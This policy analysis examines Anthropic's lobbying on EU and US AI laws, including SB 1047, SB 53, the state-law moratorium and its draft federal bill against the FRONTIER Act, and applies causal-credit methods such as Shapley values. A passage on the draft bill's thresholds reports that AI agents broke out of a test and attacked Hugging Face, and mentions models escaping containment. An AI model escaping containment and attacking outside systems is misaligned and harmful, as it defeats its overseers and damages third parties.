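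Studies of text reuse look for copied passages instead. A simple method splits each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and counts how many runs two documents share. This would detect the identical sentences in the Google and Microsoft papers. It would show that the two companies had coordinated or used a common source, but not whether the experts listened to them.

Paraphrasing defeats the method quite easily. A 12-word sentence contains eight runs of five words. If a drafter replaces the fourth and ninth words, all eight change, even though the sentence may mean the same thing. Newer software that compares meanings can detect the paraphrase, but it may also rate a demand and its opposite as similar because they concern the same subject.

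Common sources can make a company seem more influential than it was. A company's letter and the code might share a long phrase because both quote the AI Act. Researchers can reduce this error by first removing any wording that also appears in the Act or in an earlier draft.

Requests to delete something, as with California's Frontier Model Division, are even harder to trace because there is no new wording to compare. Software can look for passages that disappeared between drafts and then search for submissions that objected to them, but this would list everyone who objected without showing which objection mattered. Lobbying that softens a rule is also hard to trace. Between the code's second and third drafts, a duty to check other people's datasets for copyright problems became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. That phrase is so common in legal writing that finding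 it in a company's letter would prove very little.

A more basic obstacle for the code is that any of these methods would require the submissions themselves, with the senders' names and dates, and some record of what companies said in the workshops.

### What American public comments suggest

American federal agencies publish most of the comments they receive on proposed rules, so researchers can check how often comments lead to changes. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research, including Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Love found that in roughly two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments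 partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

This is a reason not to treat an official's mention of a company as proof of influence. It doesn't mean a third of requests succeed. Agencies don't cite every comment, and when they change a rule, they may be following someone else's advice or a court ruling.

Other studies disagree about who benefits. Early research found little sign that business had disproportionate influence on federal rules, while later work by Yackee and others, with more data, found that it did. Studies that use software to compare large numbers of comments with final rules have found only weak links, if any. That could mean comments rarely matter, or that the software misses paraphrases and deletions.

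The content of a comment may matter more than who sent it. In a survey, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil-society groups cited more research and law.

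These findings only partly apply to the EU code. American agencies must consider the comments they receive before issuing a rule, and most of those comments are public. The code's experts also heard from developers in closed workshops, where a company could supply technical information that would not show up in a study of written comments.

### What Anthropic's signature could change

Anthropic announced its intention to sign 11 days after the final text was published, so its signature could affect only whether other companies signed and how seriously people took the code.

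The Commission's list in September 2026 named 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter after complaining that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign.

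OpenAI and Mistral had committed to signing the code before Anthropic did, according to MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Google followed Anthropic on 30 July and xAI a day later. The Commission had asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, and that deadline explains the timing well enough without assuming that Google and xAI were responding to Anthropic's example.

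The companies also had their own reasons to sign. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, and the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join. With incentives this strong, Google would probably have signed regardless of what Anthropic did.

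The code's official standing did not depend on Anthropic either. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, decided that the code was an adequate way to comply with the Act. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission could adopt it without the companies' signatures, and complained that some officials had come to treat those signatures as the measure of the code's success. A general refusal would therefore have been embarrassing, but the code would have looked about as successful with 20 full signatories as it did with 21.

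If Anthropic had refused to sign, that might have mattered more than its signature did, because the signature, like its support for SB 1047, was not very surprising. If it had called the safety chapter unworkable, critics of the code could have cited a developer that was hard to accuse of opposing all rules.

The possibility that companies would refuse to sign could also have influenced the drafts. A civil-society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". That gave the most bargaining power to companies whose signatures were in doubt. Meta's chief lobbyist had threatened not to sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation. Anthropic already had a safety framework and less reason to stay out, so a similar threat from it would have been less believable. The third draft included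 several of the changes Meta wanted, but Meta still refused to sign.

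## Whether the advocacy made the law stronger or weaker

Suppose Anthropic caused every amendment lawmakers made to SB 1047 in August 2024. People could still disagree about whether Anthropic made the law stronger. On the scale of strictness used earlier, with no law at 0, the amendments moved the bill from 10 to 7, so Anthropic weakened it by three points compared with the July draft. Compared with no law, the amended bill was a gain of seven points, but Anthropic deserves credit for that gain only if the July draft would have failed.

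The most useful comparison is usually with the strictest bill that could have become law. If that bill would have rated 8 for strictness and the amended bill rated 7, the amendments weakened the law by one point more than necessary. If the limit was 7, they removed only what could never have become law. If it was 5, the amended bill was still too strict to become law, so the amendments made no difference to the law.

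### SB 1047: a needless concession or a necessary one

The argument that Anthropic weakened SB 1047 begins with the support the bill already had. Before the company wrote its July letter, the Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 and the Assembly's privacy committee had approved it. After the amendments, it passed each house with eight votes to spare, so a somewhat stricter version could probably have passed too. De Castro e Silva, the critic whom ITPro quoted, took this view and objected to a law that would apply mainly after harm had occurred.

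There is a good economic argument for that objection. The threat of paying damages deters a company only up to the value of what it owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 0.1% risk of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend $500 million on removing the risk, even though doing so would prevent $1 billion in expected harm. Penalties for poor precautions can close this gap, but the amendments limited the main penalty to cases of actual harm or imminent risk. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order compliance, which would have closed some of the gap.

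Dario Amodei and Scott Wiener both defended the amendments and could cite the requirements that remained. Developers would still have had to write and follow a safety and security protocol and undergo yearly audits, and the rules for auditors became binding. The amended bill dropped a proposed state office that would have advised on safety practices. At the time, Anthropic's staff were still finding ambiguities in a policy they had written. A stricter law might have protected people less if officials had pushed developers towards the wrong tests.

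The claim that the amendments widened the bill's support is harder to defend. Business groups and the House Democrats Lofgren and Eshoo still opposed it, and fewer senators voted for the final text than for the earlier version. Anthropic did move from withholding support to cautious approval. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, backed the bill in late August, but he cited his long record of favouring AI regulation, not the amendments.

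Any vote counts that Assembly leaders made in early August would help settle the dispute. If 41 members were already committed to the July text, the concessions achieved nothing in the Legislature. If only 35 were, and the undecided members named penalties or the Frontier Model Division as their reason, Amodei's view is much more plausible. Records from Newsom's office would matter even more, because the governor was the bill's main obstacle.

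SB 53 gives some indirect evidence of what Newsom would have signed. In his veto message, he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, yet a year later he signed SB 53, which also puts its main duties on the largest developers. He therefore more likely vetoed SB 1047 for the weight of its duties than for its coverage. If so, the strictest bill he would have signed in 2024 was probably below 7. In that case he would have vetoed the July text too, and the amendments made the bill easier to sign but did not change the outcome.

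Whether the amendments were still worthwhile depends on how much of the bill's value the amended text kept. If it kept 70%, the chance of enactment had to rise from, say, 30% to at least 43% to make up for the loss. The public evidence doesn't suggest a rise that large. Someone who valued the July text highly should therefore conclude that Anthropic's requests, so far as lawmakers followed them, probably did more to weaken the bill than to help it pass. Someone who shared Anthropic's doubts about the Division and the penalties may see no loss to make up for.

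### The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

The direction of a company's influence is easier to judge when the company is trying to stop a change. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported at the end of that month that Anthropic had lobbied members of Congress against the moratorium. Amodei also argued against it in the *New York Times*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

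In its original form, the moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53. Anyone who helped remove it therefore made regulation stronger than it would otherwise have been, even though the vote to remove it changed no state law. A researcher who compared only state laws before and after the vote would miss this effect.

The margin limits how much influence any lobby can claim over the vote itself. Removing the moratorium took a simple majority, so at least 49 senators would have had to switch sides to save it. If a company had persuaded ten of them to vote for removal, the result would have been the same without it.

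However, a lopsided vote can follow a close contest. Once senators know which side will win, those on the losing side may switch to avoid defending an unpopular position, so a provision with 48 supporters in the evening can lose 99 to 1 the next morning. There are signs that this happened in 2025. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium with its main backer, Ted Cruz, and then abandoned the deal. Support collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

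A lobby therefore had its best chance of changing the outcome before that point, by persuading a handful of wavering senators. Blackburn's stated concerns included protections for children and creative workers, but Amodei mainly argued that Congress should not block state rules without a federal transparency standard to replace them. There is no public sign that his argument changed her mind.

The moratorium had many other opponents, including 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. In May, Albergotti predicted that it would face major obstacles in Congress and the courts, and that Anthropic's federal lobbying probably wouldn't make much difference. The vote is consistent with that prediction. He also reported that the company's efforts had angered White House staff, so opposing the moratorium had a downside for Anthropic even if it changed little.

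After the Senate vote, a second attempt to preempt state laws, this time through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order assigning a group at the Justice Department to fight state AI laws. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

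The White House also intervened in individual states. In February 2026 it told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's AI transparency bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent. The bill then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Stopping the moratorium is worth less each time a later attack like this succeeds, though even failed attacks show what the states still have to lose.

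### Two bills in Illinois

In Illinois in 2026, OpenAI backed SB 3444, a bill to shield AI developers from some legal liability, and Anthropic opposed it. Blocking the bill would leave developers' liability unchanged, but stronger than it would be if the bill passed. Anthropic stood to benefit from the shield much as OpenAI did, so its opposition is hard to explain as an attempt to reduce its own legal costs.

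The state's frontier AI law came from a different bill, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that Rep. Lori Trahan's office wrote for a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, groups SB 315 with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as closely related safety laws. A state could require developers to publish safety plans and also limit their liability, so the enactment of SB 315 doesn't show that Anthropic defeated the liability shield.

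To credit Anthropic, one would need to know whether SB 3444 had enough votes before the company objected, and who else objected. OpenAI's lobbying makes credit harder to assign, because if liability law stays the same, the two companies may have had large effects that cancelled out, or neither may have had much effect.

### Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act

When a federal bill drafted by Anthropic became public, people again disputed whether the company's influence made AI law stronger or weaker. Congress already had a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft they had released in June that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

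Anthropic had published a policy framework that month. It later turned the framework into a draft bill, which it gave to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The table compares the two texts. The FRONTIER column draws on the summary by Trahan's office and the bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The other column combines CNA's account with Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026).

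| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal preemption** | No new state obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | Similar, and also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| **Power to block a model** | Commerce Secretary can order it, at first for up to 45 days; developer can then challenge the order | Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge, who owes its view no deference |
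| **Rulemaking** | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks and reviews them every year | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
| **Auditors** | Commerce licenses those who assess the very largest developers | Evaluators register with Commerce but can certify themselves |

In some respects, the proposals are closer than the table suggests. Both would allow the government to block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Both would also stop other federal agencies from suspending a model because of that kind of risk. Critics who objected to these features of Anthropic's draft could also have objected to them in the FRONTIER Act.

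The gap on auditors is also narrower for most companies. FRONTIER requires a licensed evaluator only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Other large developers need a yearly audit by a third party that has "demonstrated competence" but doesn't need a licence. They can pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, and Anthropic's draft has a similar rule.

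For the very largest developers, though, licensing makes a difference. Commerce would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if the models it had verified turned out not to be adequately safe, unless the evaluator showed that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. An evaluator that went easy on its clients would therefore risk its business.

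The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce use rulemaking to make the requirements for safety frameworks stricter over time. But Commerce could raise, not lower, the thresholds that determine which models and developers the law covers, which would tend to exempt more of them. Anthropic asked California for a similar one-way power in 2024. This similarity is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the act, because many lawmakers want to spare smaller developers.

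### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Much of the disagreement over Anthropic's draft was about what to compare it with. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the first reactions in his newsletter, thezvi. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" compared with what other developers had offered. He thought it was weaker than FRONTIER on rulemaking and emergency powers, but better on auditors' access to information and on employing them continuously. He was more critical of the lack of licences, which he expected to make auditors compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

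Nathan Calvin, who had summarised the SB 1047 amendments for one of that bill's sponsors and was now general counsel of Encode, compared the draft with existing law. He thought passing it would leave people less protected, because states and their courts would lose the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk, while the federal government would gain a power it could hardly ever use. He pointed out that the judge would have to consider the harm of blocking a model to its developer and others, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving it in use.

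Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, judged the draft by Anthropic's own June framework, in which the company said that Congress should not override state law without enacting federal rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores argued that the draft fell short of this and should therefore not preempt anything. Similarly, Hashim's main complaint about rulemaking was that if Congress overrides state laws and also prevents officials from updating the federal rules, only another act of Congress can strengthen them.

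Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics in a statement quoted by thezvi. He said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language and was not a list of everything Anthropic wanted. He added that some newer ideas, such as slowing down AI development across the industry, were not ready to put into a bill.

He conceded the most on preemption. He said Anthropic would revise the wording to clarify that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also pointed out that the draft preserved state whistleblower laws and common-law liability. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the company had called its preemption wording "not precise enough".

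Cimino defended using a court to block models. He wanted judges to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, but also to guard against abuse of a substantial power. He accepted that it would be a mistake to set the bar so high that officials never used the power. Mowshowitz replied that the comparison with workplace safety understated the danger, because a mistake with an advanced AI system might be impossible to undo. He also noted that even in workplace cases, officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the company.

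Cimino said the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion came from California law, and that it was probably time to reconsider it. In July, OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mowshowitz argued that this attack would have fallen below the threshold. In response to the related charge that Anthropic had ignored the summer's incidents, Cimino named two additions: a court could halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, and developers would have to report a model that escaped containment and gained access to outside systems. Mowshowitz called the first a big improvement.

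Anthropic had particular reasons to distrust the executive branch. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock thought someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers for fear that a president would abuse them. Mowshowitz and the journalist Kelsey Piper saw the same fear as evidence that Anthropic was putting its own protection first.

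These views depend partly on how often officials would abuse the power to block models. Suppose an agency acting alone would stop 95% of the dangerous models it targeted, but also 90% of the safe ones it targeted for bad reasons, while a court would stop 50% of the dangerous models in time and 10% of the safe ones. If half the targets were dangerous, the court would be better only if missing a dangerous model did less than about 1.8 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one. If one target in ten were dangerous, that threshold would rise to 16 times.

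Anthropic's threshold already limits the power to potential catastrophes, which could easily do 100 times as much harm as a wrongful suspension. With these numbers, the agency would be the better choice unless fewer than about 2% of its targets were dangerous. A faster court would improve Anthropic's case, but FRONTIER's orders expire and developers can challenge them, which reduces the harm from abuse.

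Anthropic's draft was weaker overall than FRONTIER on the four subjects in the table, despite its improvements elsewhere. Whether it was stronger than having no federal law depends on the value of the state powers it would remove. The draft has not become law, so for now Anthropic can have influenced only other people's bills. The draft might have weakened those bills if it let opponents of regulation point out that even Anthropic was asking for less than FRONTIER. Mowshowitz worried about this when he described the draft as a possible anchor for negotiations.

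### Trahan's change of course on preemption

A month after the leak, the FRONTIER Act moved in the opposite direction on preemption. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with what Broadband Breakfast calls "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force. In July she had praised the bill for giving developers a "single, clear national standard", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

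One might credit the change to the backlash against Anthropic's draft, but there are at least three other explanations.

| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier opposition to preemption | Trahan had already narrowed preemption between June and July | She waited until November to protect stronger state laws |
| The summer's AI incidents | The revision reportedly expands incident reporting and adds duties for AI that helps build new AI | These incidents don't directly explain why states should set stricter rules |
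| Backlash against Anthropic's draft | It began 34 days earlier, and preemption was a main complaint | Some of the same critics had praised FRONTIER in July despite its preemption clause |
| Midterm elections | They took place 16 days earlier and gave Democrats both houses of Congress | Trahan may have planned the change before the vote |

Opposition to preemption long predated Anthropic's draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the AFL-CIO union federation and the consumer group Public Citizen among those who criticised the June proposal. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the proposal could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze.

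Trahan and Obernolte responded by narrowing the preemption clause before they introduced FRONTIER, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. Bullock called the result by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, and Calvin called it "very much a step in the right direction". But *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the bill would still preempt state safeguards. Trahan therefore already had reasons to go further and had shown that she would revise the clause under pressure.

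The elections best explain why she could do so in November. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Before the elections, Trahan needed Republican support to pass anything, and a single national standard was part of what she could offer in return. From January, she would need that support much less in the House, though a president hostile to AI regulation could still veto the bill. Lau and colleagues also cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. If the backlash or the summer's incidents had been the main cause, one might have expected both Trahan and Obernolte to change position.

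Democrats also had less reason to settle for a weak bill. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wanted a pause in advanced AI development at the top of the party's agenda. Letting states keep stricter rules was a moderate demand by comparison.

The backlash may still have contributed. Bores and Calvin had made preemption a prominent issue again just before the elections, and a Democrat might not have wanted a clause like the one they were attacking. If so, Anthropic's draft helped strengthen the FRONTIER Act by provoking opposition to its own terms. That would count as influence, because the bill would otherwise have been different, but hardly as a success for the draft.

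Cimino's promise to narrow Anthropic's preemption wording could also have made it easier for Trahan to change her position. But he offered only to leave states a role in particular areas, while her revision would protect any state law stricter than the federal one. Treating this federal floor as Anthropic's request would therefore be misleading, although the floor is closer to the company's June position that states should keep full authority unless Congress passes a strong law.

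Dated drafts could separate these explanations. If a draft from before 16 October included floor preemption, Trahan didn't need the leak to think of it. If a draft written between the leak and the elections included it, the backlash explanation would be more plausible, though she could also have been preparing for a victory she expected from the polls.

None of this has produced a law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. As of 29 November, Trahan had not released the full text of her revision. Any bill this Congress doesn't pass will expire in early January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

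*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes how the argument continued at a Washington conference on 1 December. Matt Schruers, the head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wanted one national approach that companies could follow in every state. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections instead of overriding them.

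The wording of Trahan's floor will determine how much of this disagreement it resolves. A state might require developers to report incidents within 24 hours but cover fewer kinds of incident than the federal law does. Unless the bill specifies who decides whether such a law is "more protective", and whether to judge it as a whole or provision by provision, companies and states will have to settle both questions in court.

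## Dividing credit among lobbies that acted together

SB 53 had several backers who could each claim to have made it law. Scott Wiener wrote the bill, Governor Newsom's staff negotiated its final text, advocacy groups sponsored it, and Anthropic endorsed it. The but-for test counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Under this test, backers who acted together can all end up with no credit, or each end up with credit for the whole law.

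Suppose a governor will sign a bill if at least one outside supporter reassures him, and a developer and a civil-society coalition both do. He would still have signed if only one of them had spoken up, so neither passes the but-for test, even though he would have vetoed the bill if both had stayed silent. They are redundant causes, since either was enough alone. Now suppose he will sign only if both reassure him. Each can then truthfully claim that the bill would have failed without it, so adding up their claims counts one law twice.

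### Parfit's rescue missions

One way to divide credit is to give everyone who helped an equal share of the outcome. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Share-of-the-Total View in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and rejected it in the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics".

In one of his examples, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Four people are already going. A fifth could join them or save ten other people alone elsewhere. If all five save the miners, each one's equal share is 20 lives, more than ten, so the fifth person should apparently join. But then ten people die needlessly, because the other four would have saved the miners anyway.

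Equal shares can also make a contribution look too small. Suppose only four people can reach the platform and all four are needed to save the 100 people, but one of the four could save 50 lives elsewhere. Her equal share of the rescue is 25 lives, which suggests she should leave. If she does, the rescue fails and 50 more people die than if she had stayed.

Parfit considered repairing the view by adjusting each person's share for its effect on everyone else's. The unneeded fifth rescuer gets 20 lives but reduces the other four shares from 25 to 20, so her total is zero. The indispensable fourth rescuer gets 25 and makes possible three other shares of 25, so her total is 100. These answers are right, but they are now the but-for effects of each person's decision and no longer shares, and the totals for the four indispensable rescuers add up to 400 lives when only 100 people were in danger.

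The but-for test also had a problem, which Parfit illustrated with two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him, so neither shooter made him worse off. Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, and can be right because it belongs to a set that together helps someone. He limited the set to the acts of the smallest group whose members, by all acting differently, would have prevented the outcome. Without this limit, Fred Astaire would count as one of the killers, since the man would also have lived if both shooters and Astaire had acted differently.

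This limit has an odd result if a bill needed its author, the governor, and at least one of two supporters. The smallest group that could have stopped the bill is then one person, either the author or the governor, so the supporters get no credit even as a pair, unless one takes the politicians' backing for granted.

Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he wrote that "we never need to appeal to these effects", meaning the effects of what people do together. He now held that the two shooters together acted wrongly but that neither did individually, if one judges only by what each act changed. Whether to blame them was a separate question that depended on what each intended and had reason to believe. Other philosophers also disputed the original argument. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Jackson saw nothing wrong with judging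 acts one at a time by their effects. Eggleston thought Parfit was right to reject that approach, but that rejecting it committed him to valuing mere participation, which was hard to reconcile with his attack on equal shares.

Parfit's later view suits lobbying fairly well. A company that supports a good bill without knowing whether others will do the same may deserve praise, even if its support proves unnecessary. But that praise is for trying, and is not evidence of how much the company affected the outcome.

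### Degrees of responsibility

Computer scientists have tried to give redundant causes a number greater than zero. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No voter passes the but-for test, since the candidate would have won 10 to 1. But if five of the others had voted the other way, the result would have been 6 to 5, and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. They define the degree of responsibility as:

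1 ÷ (N + 1)

A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would make the outcome depend on that person. Each voter for the winner has a degree of responsibility of 1/6 in an 11–0 election and 1 in a 6–5 election. Someone who is not a cause of the outcome gets 0.

The California Senate gave SB 53 final approval with 29 votes when 21 were enough. Eight supporters would have had to change sides before any other supporter's vote became decisive, so each of the 29 had a degree of responsibility of 1/9. These degrees add up to about 3.2 rather than 1, so they can't be shares of the credit. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern also warned that a degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability.

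Chockler and Halpern's method can take timing into account. In an example they borrow, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test even though her rock broke it. In a model that records whose rock hit, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. A lobby is in Billy's position if it makes a persuasive case to a governor who has already decided to sign. If Newsom made up his mind about SB 53 before 8 September 2025, the day Anthropic endorsed it, Anthropic's support came too late to be a cause of his signature.

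Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame for cases where people don't know all the facts when they act. It is roughly the degree of responsibility someone should expect to have. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

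### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, does divide the whole outcome into shares. Imagine the participants joining one at a time, and record how much each adds at the moment it joins. A participant's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every possible order. For participant i, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

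Here n is the number of participants, v(S) is what a group S would achieve alone, |S| is its size, and the sum covers every group that does not include i. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S have joined before i.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) lists the properties that single out the Shapley value as a rule for dividing credit. The values always add up to the total, participants who contribute equally get equal values, and someone who never adds anything gets zero. The value of a two-step project is the sum of the values for each step, so nobody can gain credit by waiting to go last. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus. Each has a Shapley value of one half, even though his but-for effect is zero because the other would have supplied it.

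To apply this to SB 53, we can group its backers into three participants. G is the bloc of Wiener, the legislative leadership and Newsom, without whom the bill could not become law. A is the developer, Anthropic. C is the coalition of civil-society groups that sponsored and supported the bill. The outcome is worth 1 if the bill becomes law and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose G needs the support of either A or C, but not both. There are six orders in which the three could join:

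| Order | Who adds the support that makes the bill pass |
|---|---|
| G, A, C | A |
| G, C, A | C |
| A, G, C | G |
| A, C, G | G |
| C, G, A | G |
| C, A, G | G |

A makes the difference in one order out of six, so its Shapley value is 1/6. C also gets 1/6, and G gets 4/6. Sempere finds the same split for an organisation with one job to fill and two qualified applicants. The organisation gets two-thirds of the credit for the work, and each applicant gets a sixth.

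If the bill needs all three participants, whoever joins last makes the difference. Each is last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 1/3 of the credit. If the bill needs only G, A and C never add anything, so G gets all the credit.

| What was enough for the bill to become law | A's but-for effect | A's degree of responsibility | A's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| G with either A or C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
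| Only G, A and C together | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| G alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three measures agree only when the developer's support was irrelevant.

### An estimate for SB 53's passage

Nobody outside the governor's office knows which row of the table describes SB 53, so the probabilities here are illustrative. G alone gets 70%, because Newsom had commissioned the report behind the bill, his staff had negotiated the text before Anthropic endorsed it, and the Senate passed it with eight votes to spare. G with either supporter gets 20%, and the row where the bill needed all three gets 10%.

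A's expected but-for effect is then:

0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.10

Its expected Shapley value is:

0.2 × 1/6 + 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 0 ≈ 0.07

With these weights, there is a 10% chance that SB 53 would have failed without Anthropic's support, and Anthropic's share of the credit for the bill's passage is about 7%. C gets the same 7% and G gets the remaining 87%. Anthropic's expected degree of responsibility is higher, at 0.20, because Anthropic gets half a point on that measure whenever either supporter alone would have been enough.

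The next table varies the weights.

| G with either A or C | All three needed | G alone | A's expected but-for effect | A's expected Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 2% | 88% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The probability that the bill needed all three matters most. Moving ten percentage points to that case from the G-alone case raises the but-for effect by 0.10 and the Shapley value by 0.03. Moving them instead to the case where either supporter was enough does not change the but-for effect and raises the Shapley value by less than 0.02. The Shapley value exceeds the but-for effect only if it is more than four times as likely that either supporter was enough as that all three were needed, as in the third row.

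Different evidence would change each weight. A dated note showing that Newsom had decided before 8 September to sign would shift nearly all the probability to G alone. Evidence that his staff wanted a respected outsider to vouch for the bill, and didn't mind which one, would make redundant support more likely. The case for all three would require evidence that he was still undecided in mid-September and wanted both a developer's assurance about compliance and the sponsors' backing.

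Average results for lobbying suggest that 10% may be too high. In the data Cohen and colleagues studied, letters of support were associated with a rise in a strong bill's chance of clearing committee from 90% to about 91.5%. If the letters caused all of that increase, fewer than 2% of such successes depended on them. The second row of the table is close to this average. Anthropic's endorsement was more unusual than most letters, which is a reason for a higher estimate, but there is no direct evidence of how Newsom reacted to it.

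The three rows also leave out the plausible case in which a governor worried about harm to the industry needed a developer's support and no number of advocacy groups could have replaced it. If G and A were both needed and C was not, A's but-for effect is 1 and its Shapley value is 1/2. Moving five percentage points from G alone to this case would raise Anthropic's but-for effect to 0.15 and its Shapley value to about 0.09. The 70% can include the case in which G and C were both needed and A was not, because it doesn't change Anthropic's score.

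Another weakness of the Shapley value is that it depends on how one groups the participants. Counting Wiener, the Legislature and Newsom as three indispensable participants instead of one bloc lowers Anthropic's value to 1/20 if either supporter was enough and to 1/5 if the bill needed everyone. With the original weights, Anthropic's expected share drops from about 0.07 to 0.03, although nothing about the politics has changed. Anthropic's but-for effect is still 0.10. Sempere found the same problem in an example about vaccination in India. A charity that sends reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

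### A separate estimate for the content

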